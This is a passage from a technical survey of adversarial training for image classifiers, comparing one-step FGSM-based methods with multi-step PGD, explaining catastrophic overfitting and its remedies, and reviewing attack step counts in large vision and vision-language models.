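The results of the fresh attacks depend heavily on the number of steps. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's output with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. They conclude that the decomposition withstands about 20 steps but not 160. They don't aim for complete robustness, because a strong enough attack can add up many small, random effects that have little to do with how the model works.

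## Training with a single attack step, and how it compares at equal cost

One-step training takes two full passes per weight update. Plain FGSM training, its original form, collapses on CIFAR-10 because of catastrophic overfitting. Several changes that add little computation prevent this collapse at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The best one-step methods now come within about half a point of multi-step training with weight averaging, in less than half the time. The comparison somewhat favors the one-step methods, because the multi-step baseline doesn't use their extra penalties and could also run for fewer epochs.

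### A random start

Researchers had long dismissed FGSM training as ineffective when Wong and colleagues revived it in 2020. Their main change was to start each attack from a random point in the box instead of the clean picture. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

| Start of the attack | α (levels) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
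|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Clean picture, training stopped early | 8 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Perturbation from the previous minibatch | 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random point | 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random point, training stopped early | 16 | 70.93% | 40.38% |

The inherited start used in free training (third row) does almost as well as a random start. Wong and colleagues concluded that free training works mainly because its attacks start away from the clean picture. Robust accuracy rose with the step size α up to 10 levels, and fell to zero once α exceeded 11.

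In the rows marked "stopped early", the network was tested during training with a 5-step PGD attack on one minibatch of training images, and training stopped when robust accuracy dropped suddenly. Stopping early preserves much of the robustness but lowers clean accuracy by about 15 points, because the network has not finished learning.

An earlier method from 2017 also used a random start, but with a more restricted starting point and half the step size. When Wong and colleagues ran it ten times on MNIST, robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. Their version averaged 86.21% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

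They also ruled out gradient masking in one small case. If a network is small enough to analyse exactly, a solver can prove that no allowed perturbation changes a picture's label. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the solver proved this for 96.8% of pictures after one-step training and 96.7% after 40-step training. The networks had only two convolutional layers, and the proof takes too long at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3.

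### Parity with PGD depends on the baseline

Wong and colleagues described one-step training as being as effective as PGD training. On CIFAR-10, this claim relies on the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had reported in 2017 for a different network under a weaker test. Wong and colleagues also trained a 7-step network with their own fast learning-rate schedule, and it was clearly more robust:

| Training | Epochs | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
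|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, α = 10/255 | 30 | 12.2 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Free, m = 8 | 96 | 20.9 | 78.38% | 46.18% |
| 7-step PGD | 40 | 68.8 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Training with seven attack steps instead of one added 4.6 points of robustness but took 5.7 times as long. Free training was as robust as one-step training, but it took 70% longer and its clean accuracy was five points lower.

One-step training is the better choice when very little training time is available. Wong and colleagues looked for the shortest run of each method that reached 45% robust accuracy. One-step training took 6.3 minutes, while free training and 7-step PGD each took about 17.5 minutes. With an hour available, 7-step PGD would do better unless one-step training kept improving over longer runs. Longer runs also make one-step training more likely to collapse.

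On ImageNet, one-step training took 12.1 hours and reached 43.43% robust accuracy at ε = 2/255, compared with 43.28% for free training. At 4/255 it reached 30.18%, compared with 31.08% for free training, and its clean accuracy was five points lower. Free training took 52.2 hours in the published comparison, 4.3 times as long, but that run used full precision. With mixed precision for both methods, it took 3.2 times as long. One-step training also used smaller images in its early epochs. When Wong and colleagues gave free training the same schedule and number of passes, it reached only 27.81% at 4/255, though they did not tune it for that schedule.

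The time savings are similar when the budget limits the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, which took 1.2 hours with no attack, 2.9 with one step and 9.1 with seven. One-step training gave better accuracy than 7-step training against small perturbations but worse accuracy against large ones.

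### How the collapse unfolds

FGSM is a good attack on a network that has just begun training. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine between the input gradient at the clean picture and the gradient at a random point in the box. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The cosine was 0.85 before training and 0.95 shortly before the collapse, so the gradient at the clean picture pointed in roughly the same direction as the gradient across most of the box.

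The collapse came at about epoch 23. Within one epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, and the cosine dropped to 0.05.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training and saved the weights many times per epoch. First, the training attack and a PGD attack began to point in different directions. The cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 minibatches, while PGD accuracy still looked normal. Then most of the robustness disappeared within about 75 minibatches, a fifth of an epoch. Images the network had classified by a narrow margin became vulnerable first.

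The collapse does not show up in an ordinary training log. Between two saved checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Testing with 3-step PGD also misses the collapse, since the collapsed network kept 86% accuracy against it.

Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network with FGSM perturbations of different lengths (ε). Accuracy was high near the length used in training but dropped sharply at 2/255, a quarter of that length, even though the perturbation had the same direction as the training attack. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting because the network resists only certain values of ε.

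### Why one step invites it

As the two-pixel example showed, training against FGSM can lower the loss at the point FGSM reaches while the true maximum loss rises. The network only has to change its gradient at the clean picture so that FGSM produces a harmless perturbation. Each new attack then produces another harmless example, so the network is effectively training on clean pictures.

Wong and colleagues first thought that the cause was a lack of variety. Plain FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, and a random start also produces changes in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion rejected this explanation because 10-step PGD training works just as well when every perturbation ends at a corner of the box. They argued that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter, which keeps it in the region where the linear approximation is accurate. For a random start and one clipped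 step, the root-mean-square change in a pixel value is

```
ε · √( 1/3 + r²/2 − r³/6 ),   where r = α/ε
```

With ε = 8 levels, this gives a perturbation length of 6.5 levels for α = 8, 7.1 for α = 10 and 8 for α = 16. A plain FGSM perturbation also has a length of 8 levels, and training collapsed both with plain FGSM and with α = 16.

If this explanation is right, a shorter FGSM step should work without any randomness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this and reached 45.35% robust accuracy with a step of 7 levels from the clean picture, compared with 45.60% with a step of 10 levels from a random start. Both figures come from runs with early stopping. Plain FGSM with the full step reached 36.35% under the same conditions.

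### Larger budgets and additional steps

Collapse is more likely at a larger ε, where the loss is harder to keep linear. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM worked up to an ε of 6/255. Adding a random start extended this to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs at 6/255. The comparison at 6/255 is based on one run of each method, but it suggests that a random start is not always safer.

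A second attack step makes the shortcut harder to use because the attack computes a new gradient where the first step ended. The earlier two-pixel loss, a + 0.2b − cab, shows why two steps may still be too few. Suppose training against FGSM has raised c to 1. The first full step goes to (1, 1), where the loss is 0.2. The second goes to (1, 0), where the loss is 1.0. The gradient with respect to c is −ab, which is zero at that point, so the training update leaves the faulty curvature unchanged. A third step goes to (1, −1), where the loss is 1.8 and the training update lowers c.

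In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on real networks, two-step PGD and free training also collapsed, though at larger perturbation budgets than plain FGSM did. Ten-step training did not collapse at any budget they tried, up to 16/255.

### Penalizing gradient misalignment

GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty when the gradient changes direction within the box:

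```
penalty = λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ]
```

where η is a random point in the box and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the two gradients are parallel, the penalty is zero. Only their directions count, so the network can't avoid the penalty by making its gradients smaller.

They based the penalty on what they saw in a network with a single layer of four filters, which also collapsed. During the collapse, one filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, and its weights grew much larger than those of the other filters. Removing that filter raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so they penalized the misalignment itself.

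With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse at budgets up to 32/255 or in runs of up to 200 epochs. GradAlign also stopped 2-step PGD from collapsing at 16/255. However, FGSM training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training, because updating the weights requires differentiating through a gradient. By the K + 1 rule, that is about as long as 5-step PGD training.

GradAlign's protection also seems to depend on the settings. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at ε = 16/255. The best weights before the collapse reached 17.02% accuracy under AutoAttack. A different learning-rate schedule or value of λ might explain the disagreement.

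### Larger noise without clipping

N-FGSM, from *Make Some Noise* (2022), adds random noise to the picture and then takes an FGSM step from there:

```
η ← random point with every |ηᵢ| ≤ k
δ ← η + α · sign( ∇ₓL(x + η) )
```

The noise limit k can exceed ε, and the method does not clip the result back into the box. It treats the noisy picture as a new training picture, like a crop or a mirror image, and attacks that. The method needs no additional passes, and training takes almost the same time as with plain FGSM.

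N-FGSM casts doubt on the idea that shorter perturbations prevent collapse. With k = 16 levels and α = 8, for example, the root-mean-square change would be about 12 levels, 50% more than with plain FGSM. A better explanation might be that large noise spreads the starting points so widely that the gradient can't be misleading at all of them.

### Adapting the step size

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, sets its step size by comparing the attack's gradient, g, with the pixel gradient from the weight update that follows, g′. The step size for the next minibatch is

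```
v  = running average of  sign(g) · g′ / Σ|gᵢ|
α* = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) )
```

If the loss is linear, g′ equals g and v is 1, so SORA takes the longest step allowed, 2ε. With ε = 8/255, it takes this step whenever v is above about 0.68. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between 0 and α*, which prevents the network from adapting to a single perturbation length.

On CIFAR-10, SORA's step size stayed at its maximum for almost all of training, so adapting it made little difference. Adaptation mattered much more on PathMNIST, a collection of medical tissue images, where N-FGSM reached 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack and SORA reached 35.54%. Nearly all of SORA's benefit on this dataset came from adapting the step size to curvature. Removing that adaptation cut its accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random lengths cut it only to 45.35%.

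The other methods used settings from earlier papers, chosen for different datasets. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere. A remedy that works on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail without warning on new data.

### Drifting weights

To explain the collapse, Pan took 12 points in training around it and, at each one, moved step by step from a running average of the weights to the current weights, recomputing the FGSM attack at every step. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path, but on the paths to collapsed weights the model lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift into a fragile region in a direction that hardly changes the training loss, so training can't bring them back.

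The loss may be less flat than the 7.5% change suggests, because Pan used label smoothing, which trains the network to assign some probability to the wrong classes. At this setting, a perfect network would still have a loss of about 1.44, while evenly spread guesses give 2.30. A 7.5% change in a loss of 2 therefore covers about a sixth of that range. The jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded also suggests that the collapse improves the training objective.

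The drift affects the running average of the weights later than it affects the current weights. Pan therefore resets the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under 10-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. The drop never exceeded 6.5 points in healthy runs, and it was at least 9.6 points in the first abnormal epoch of each collapse. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

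The reset works only with a training method that keeps the average robust, so it fails with plain FGSM training. Pan attributes this failure to a steady bias in that method's drift, which eventually shifts the average too. But Pan measured the drift in this same method, so random wandering can't fully explain the collapse there.

### A backdoor-like shortcut

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network outputs a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal that label. A network that learns to use this signal could label FGSM examples correctly without resisting other perturbations. This would also explain why FGSM accuracy sometimes exceeds clean accuracy after a collapse.

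To test the idea, they kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and penalized perturbations that resembled their class average. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255, one-step training with a random start ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack without the penalty and 14.76% with it.

They also found that collapsed networks had a few weights far from the average size in their layer, like the overgrown filter in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network. Penalizing these outliers kept all three runs stable and gave 15.70%. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent the collapse. Retraining a collapsed network on clean pictures for one epoch could restore stable training, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to come back.

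These experiments support the idea of a shortcut, but don't establish that it works like a backdoor trigger. Penalties on gradients, outputs and weights can all prevent collapse, so the success of any one penalty is weak evidence about what caused the collapse. Zhao and colleagues also found that FGSM perturbations within a class were less alike than PGD perturbations, which is hard to reconcile with a signal shared by the whole class.

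### The FastAT benchmark

Published results for one-step methods are hard to compare because the networks, schedules and tests differ. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase in April 2026. Each trained for 100 epochs with three random seeds, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant on Tiny-ImageNet. They kept the weights that did best against 10-step PGD on held-out pictures. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds:

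| Training | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 28,573 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 15,309 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 11,463 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 11,200 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 35,944 |
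| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 8,163 |
| Free | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 | 13.51 ± 0.12% | 8,293 |
| PGD without averaging | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 28,575 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 8,129 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 8,109 |

NuAT penalizes differences between the output scores for clean and attacked pictures, treating the whole minibatch as one matrix. LIET tries to prevent collapse by removing label information during training. FGSM-PGI starts from stored gradient information.

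On CIFAR-10, LIET came within 0.5 points of PGD with weight averaging in 37% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, it took 40% of the time and scored 0.1 points higher, which is less than the variation between seeds. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM was the strongest of the methods that took about as long as plain FGSM. It beat free training by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, in about the same time. GradAlign took longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet and was less robust.

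A one-step method that does well on one dataset can do poorly on another. NuAT was the best one-step method on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 14.41%, compared with 26.64% for LIET. On Tiny-ImageNet, its accuracy was about half of LIET's.

Plain FGSM scored above zero because Pan and Yao selected weights from before the collapse, but this selection can fail. ELLE, a method that encourages a linear loss, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which fits two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. Its average under 10-step PGD, the attack used for selection, was still 50.74% with a standard deviation of 3.46 points, so that attack had not exposed the failed run.

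Ordinary PGD tests also favour one-step methods. Under 50-step PGD, LIET was 1.8 points more robust than PGD training with weight averaging, but under AutoAttack it was 0.5 points less robust. Wong and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks only with PGD, so the true gap between their one-step and 7-step networks may exceed 4.6 points.

### The benchmark's limits

Pan is also an author of LIET and of FGSM-UAP, another method in the benchmark. The shared code and published settings make bias easier to detect, but the authors knew their own methods better than the other ones.

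The paper states that every method used weight averaging, yet its tables list PGD both with and without it. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM had the same peak memory as PGD with averaging, while PGD without averaging used less, by about the size of two copies of the network's weights. The one-step methods therefore probably did use averaging, so the 44.33% for PGD without it is the wrong baseline for them. N-FGSM scores 3.4 points higher than that baseline but 2.7 points lower than PGD with averaging.

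Pan and Yao give the number and size of the PGD steps only in the configuration files, so readers of the paper can't tell whether the baseline attack covers the whole box of allowed perturbations or how much time a shorter attack would save. The benchmark also uses only small networks and one perturbation budget, 8/255, so it doesn't test the larger budgets at which one-step training is most fragile.

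You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, who did not devise any of the competing methods, provide a useful check. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and they state the PGD settings: ten steps of 2/255. The last column adds the loss function that they propose:

| Training | Hours | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 2.34 | 48.33% | 49.91% |
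| FGSM-PGI | 0.89 | 48.41% | 48.35% |
| FGSM-UAP | 1.18 | 47.75% | 47.76% |
| GradAlign | 3.02 | 45.75% | 47.33% |
| N-FGSM | 0.58 | 45.17% | 47.00% |
| Free | 0.30 | 41.38% | 42.82% |

FGSM-PGI again matched PGD in well under half the time. GradAlign again took a long time to train and brought little benefit. PGD took 4.0 times as long as N-FGSM here and 3.6 times as long in Pan and Yao's benchmark, so the benchmark's baseline plausibly used 10 steps, though a somewhat shorter attack would also be consistent with that ratio.

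The new loss adds two terms to the loss on the clean image, both of which penalize changes in the output scores under attack. It raised PGD's accuracy from level with FGSM-PGI to about 1.6 points ahead, but did not improve FGSM-PGI, which already penalizes such changes. Much of the apparent parity between one-step and multi-step training may therefore come from comparing PGD without an extra penalty to one-step methods that have one.

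### Equal epochs and equal time

Both comparisons give every method the same number of epochs, so PGD gets far more computation. If training time were equal instead, PGD with weight averaging would complete only about 37 epochs in Pan and Yao's benchmark, based on the 2,605 seconds that LIET took. Gowal and colleagues lost less than a point when they halved 10-step training from 200 epochs to 100, and Wong and colleagues' 7-step network needed only 40 epochs. A 37-epoch PGD run might therefore lose little, but neither comparison includes such a run.

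Pan's later method makes the strongest case for one-step training so far. It combines NuAT's penalty with a second penalty on individual pictures, and uses the weight reset as a safeguard. Under the benchmark's rules, it reached these AutoAttack accuracies:

| Dataset | Pan's one-step method | PGD with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 50.49 ± 0.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.15 ± 0.04% | 26.90 ± 0.17% |
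| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.47 ± 0.11% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

A CIFAR run took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it, but Pan points out that four runs without a collapse can't rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. In another run, validation accuracy stayed high while test robustness disappeared, so nothing triggered the reset. Pan also tuned the strength of the penalties separately for each dataset, and repeating that search on new data could easily use up the hour saved on each run.

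## Step counts in large image models and language models

Researchers who train large image models now usually take one to three attack steps per update, down from 30 in 2018, mostly to save computation. The few experiments that test this reduction suggest that two or three steps are enough at the usual ImageNet perturbation budget of 4/255, but they don't compare three steps with ten. For language models, the kind of search matters more than the number of steps, because replacing words takes far more computation than shifting the numbers that represent them.

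### Thirty steps on 128 processors

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD training on ImageNet, which used ten attack steps and 53 machines, including three backups. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) used 30 attack steps, with ε = 16 and α = 1 on the 0–255 scale, and spread each batch of 4,096 images over 128 GPUs. Training took 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for a ResNet-152, or about 4,900 and 6,700 GPU-hours.

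Training with 30 attack steps takes 31 times the computation of ordinary training under the K + 1 rule. Xie and colleagues give the figure as about 30 times. The 110 epochs contain about 34,000 weight updates, each with 31 passes in sequence, so the ResNet-152 had to complete one pass every 0.18 seconds to finish in 52 hours.

The ResNet-152 kept 52.5% accuracy under a 10-step attack that aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class. Adding blocks that filter noise from the network's internal values raised this to 55.7%, and the modified network kept 42.6% under 2,000 steps. In the later sweep in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, training with 5 steps instead of 30 lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Five steps need 6 passes per update, about a fifth as many as 30 steps need.

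### A smaller budget and fewer steps

Later ImageNet work mostly uses ε = 4/255 and untargeted attacks, which can cause any error. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes this setting as the most common, and as harder to defend against than the targeted attack. It uses two attack steps to train a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence.

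The smaller budget still makes a short attack more effective. A pixel value has to cross at most 8 levels instead of 32, so two steps of 4 levels can take it from one edge of its range to the other. The loss also curves less across a smaller box, as the two-pixel example showed.

The table shows published results at 4/255. The passes count K + 1 for each epoch:

| Network | K | Epochs | Passes per picture | AutoAttack |
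|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 5 | 10 | 60 | 38.61% |
| XCiT-S12 | 1 | 100 | 200 | 41.78% |
| XCiT-L12 | 1 | 100 | 200 | 43.78% |
| XCiT-L12 | 2 | 100 | 300 | 47.60% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 | 300 | 900 | 53.5% |
| Swin-B | 3 | 300 | 1,200 | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | 3 | 300 | 1,200 | 59.6% |

The first row comes from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), which used five attack steps of size 2/255 but trained for only ten epochs to save time. The other Swin-B used fewer steps per update but 20 times as many passes in total, and was 17.6 points more robust. The training recipes also differ, but the extra attack steps evidently did not make up for the short run.

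The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists one to three attack steps for each of 13 robust ImageNet networks. It lists two steps for two ConvNeXt-B networks, but another paper lists three for the same networks, so small differences in reported step counts may be errors.

### Where one step was too few

In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained three sizes of the XCiT transformer with a one-step attack. The largest, XCiT-L12, scored 43.78% under AutoAttack, less than the 45.24% of the middle-sized XCiT-M12. Under ordinary 10-step PGD, XCiT-L12 scored slightly higher, with 52.22% against 51.50%.

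A second attack step raised the largest network to 47.60% and, by the K + 1 rule, took 50% more computation. Each step count was run only once, but the comparison shows that one step can be too few even at 4/255 and that a short PGD test can miss the problem. The one-step network had not collapsed completely, unlike many networks that undergo catastrophic overfitting.

Other changes to the recipe helped more and needed no extra passes. On the smallest network, XCiT-S12, removing heavy data augmentation (strong random alterations of the training images) raised AutoAttack accuracy by 9.42 points, and a stronger penalty on large weights added another 3.00. Debenedetti and colleagues found that few-step attacks were more effective throughout training with the lighter recipe, so part of the improvement may come from stronger attack steps. Training took 19.5 hours for the smallest network and 39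 hours for the largest on 64 Google TPU v4 cores.

### The AdvXL ablation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, provide the most direct test of low step counts. Their method, AdvXL, begins with long pre-training on small pictures under a weak attack, followed by short fine-tuning on full-size pictures under a stronger one. By default, a ViT-B/16 trains for 200 epochs on pictures 112 pixels wide with one step, then for 20 epochs on pictures 224 pixels wide with three. They varied the attack in one stage while keeping the default in the other:

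| Stage varied | K | α (levels) | Cost of that stage | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Pre-training | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| Pre-training | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 4 | 2.0 | 73.0% | 52.5% |

Extra steps in pre-training doubled the compute for that stage without improving robustness, even though the attack's reach rose from 4 to 9 levels. This agrees with the results on smaller networks in which weak attacks were enough early in training. In fine-tuning, the second step added 1.7 points and the third only 0.2. Some of the gain from the second step may come from greater reach, because two steps of 4 levels can cross the whole range but a single step cannot.

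Fine-tuning on full-size images raised the score more than adding attack steps did. The network scored 39.3% without fine-tuning, 50.6% after fine-tuning with one attack step, and 52.5% with three.

Some evidence supports the low step count in AdvXL, but it comes from a test that covers only one network size and uses 20-step PGD instead of AutoAttack. The XCiT-L12 result shows why both limits matter. Wang, Li and colleagues used two attack steps in pre-training for their larger ViT-H and ViT-g networks, so those results don't show that one step would have been enough.

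The earlier results at small budgets, where steps beyond the first added little, also support stopping at two or three steps. The evidence lacks a run of a large ImageNet network with ten steps at 4/255, trained for as many epochs as a three-step run and tested with AutoAttack.

On ImageNet, adversarial training methods that use less compute still produce less robust models. *EasyRobust* (2025), a training toolkit, reports a ResNet-50 that is 6.32 points more robust under AutoAttack than one from free training and 8.66 points more than one from FGSM training. The recipes also differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the attack.

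### Training on billions of pictures

The largest AdvXL network, a ViT-g/14 with a billion parameters, was pre-trained with two attack steps on 5.12 billion samples from a web collection, then fine-tuned with three. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The best earlier network, the Swin-L in the table above, reached 59.6% with about a twelfth of the computation.

Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that full-resolution training with the stronger attack throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation. Most of the saving comes from pre-training on pictures 84 pixels wide, which have a sixteenth as many pixels as the 336-pixel pictures used at the end. Taking two attack steps instead of three saves only a further factor of 4/3, and the two factors multiply to about 21, close to the published estimate.

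Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, raised the step count as the pictures grew. They trained a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, in three stages:

| Picture width | K | ε | Samples | Estimated share of computation | Cost of one more step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion | 52% | 17% |
| 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million | 28% | 7% |
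| 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million | 20% | 4% |

The last two columns are estimates that assume the compute for a pass grows with the number of pixels, and the final column gives the increase as a share of the whole run. Adding a step in the last stage takes about a quarter as much compute as adding one in the first, so late training is a good time for a longer attack.

The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's processors. Without training specifically on ImageNet's labels, the model correctly classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet pictures and 60.0% under two strong attacks at 4/255. The best earlier robust CLIP model in the comparison scored 42.5% under attack. The new model was also larger and trained on far more data, and Wang, Xie and colleagues report no comparison of different step counts. The result therefore shows that two to four steps can work at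 this scale, but not whether more steps would help.

### Scaling laws with the step count fixed

A scaling law predicts how a network's performance changes with its size, its training data and the available computation. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but kept the number of attack steps K at 10 and the step size α at 2/255 in every run. The laws can therefore be used to divide computation between a larger network and more images, but not to decide whether another attack step would be a better use of it.

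The missing comparison could matter a great deal. With their loss function, a training update with K attack steps takes as much computation as 7 + 2K forward passes, which is 27 for 10 steps and 11 for two. With the same total computation, two-step training could therefore run about 2.5 times as many updates or use a correspondingly larger network.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that when training on high-quality generated images, network size and data should grow at roughly the same rate. Using their scaling laws, they trained a network with less than a third as many parameters as the previous record holder and gained about one point under AutoAttack for the same computation. Two-step training could save more computation than following these laws, but at CIFAR-10's perturbation budget of 8/255 it could also reduce robustness by several points. Only a scaling study that varies the number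 of attack steps, K, can show which effect is larger.

The laws also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Some perturbations at 8/255 change what the picture appears to show, so a longer training attack can't remove this limit. Three people classified the attacked pictures that fooled the best network, and they disagreed with the original labels often enough to imply an average human accuracy of about 90% on the whole test set.

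### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so it needs far fewer updates than training from scratch. With ten attack steps, each update still takes about 11 times as much compute as a standard update, but the total may remain feasible.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes the adversarial fine-tuning of a 20-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The fine-tuning took 9,000 updates of 24 images each on one machine with four H100 GPUs. The attack used two steps of 2/255, and the paper gives efficiency as a reason for using so few.

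These steps may be too short for the largest perturbation limit. One run used ε = 12, presumably on the 0–255 scale, but two steps of 2 levels can move a pixel value by at most 4 levels, a third of that limit. Raising the step size α to 6/255 would let two steps from the clean image reach the limit without adding a pass, though the steps would be coarse.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used more steps with a pretrained model. They connected their robust CLIP to a language model and fine-tuned the combination to answer questions about pictures, using three steps at a budget of 4/255 and five at 8/255. In a question-answering test under attack at 8/255, accuracy was 41.1% without this adversarial fine-tuning, 43.9% with the three-step version and 52.4% with the five-step version. On clean pictures, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 73.8% and 69.5%, respectively. Since the number of steps and the budget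 changed together, the extra steps may not be the cause of the extra robustness.

The second version trained for about 1.5 days on 32 graphics processors. The model failed completely when training started from an ordinary CLIP instead of the robust one, so the fine-tuning, which took little compute, depended on adversarial pre-training that took a lot.

### Updating fewer weights does not shorten the attack

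Researchers often reduce the cost of fine-tuning by updating only a few of the weights. LoRA, the best-known method, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, instead update the 5% of weights in the network's main layers that have the largest gradients under attack. They call the method SAFT. On CIFAR-10 with a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet, they measured:

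| Training | Weights updated | Peak memory (GiB) | Seconds per update | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.2 million | 6.55 | 1.118 | 41.16% |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 6.13 | 1.629 | 38.63% |
| SAFT | 3.1 million | 5.58 | 1.114 | 41.61% |

SAFT matched full training in robustness but saved no time. It used 15% less memory because it stores gradients and optimizer data for fewer weights. LoRA took 46% longer per update than full training, probably because every attack step also passes through the added matrices.

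Even with frozen weights, each attack step has to backpropagate through the whole network to the pixels. SAFT also computes all the weight gradients before discarding most of them. Skipping them would reduce the computation only slightly when the attack has many steps. The weight gradients make up 2 of the 4K + 6 units in an update under the transformer operation counts given earlier, or about 4% when K is 10.

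The paper gives ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255 but not K, the number of attack steps used in training, so readers can't tell how much of the time per update the attack takes. It also doesn't compare different values of K. A full run of 40 epochs would take 4.84 hours, and choosing which weights to update takes one more epoch, about 7 minutes.

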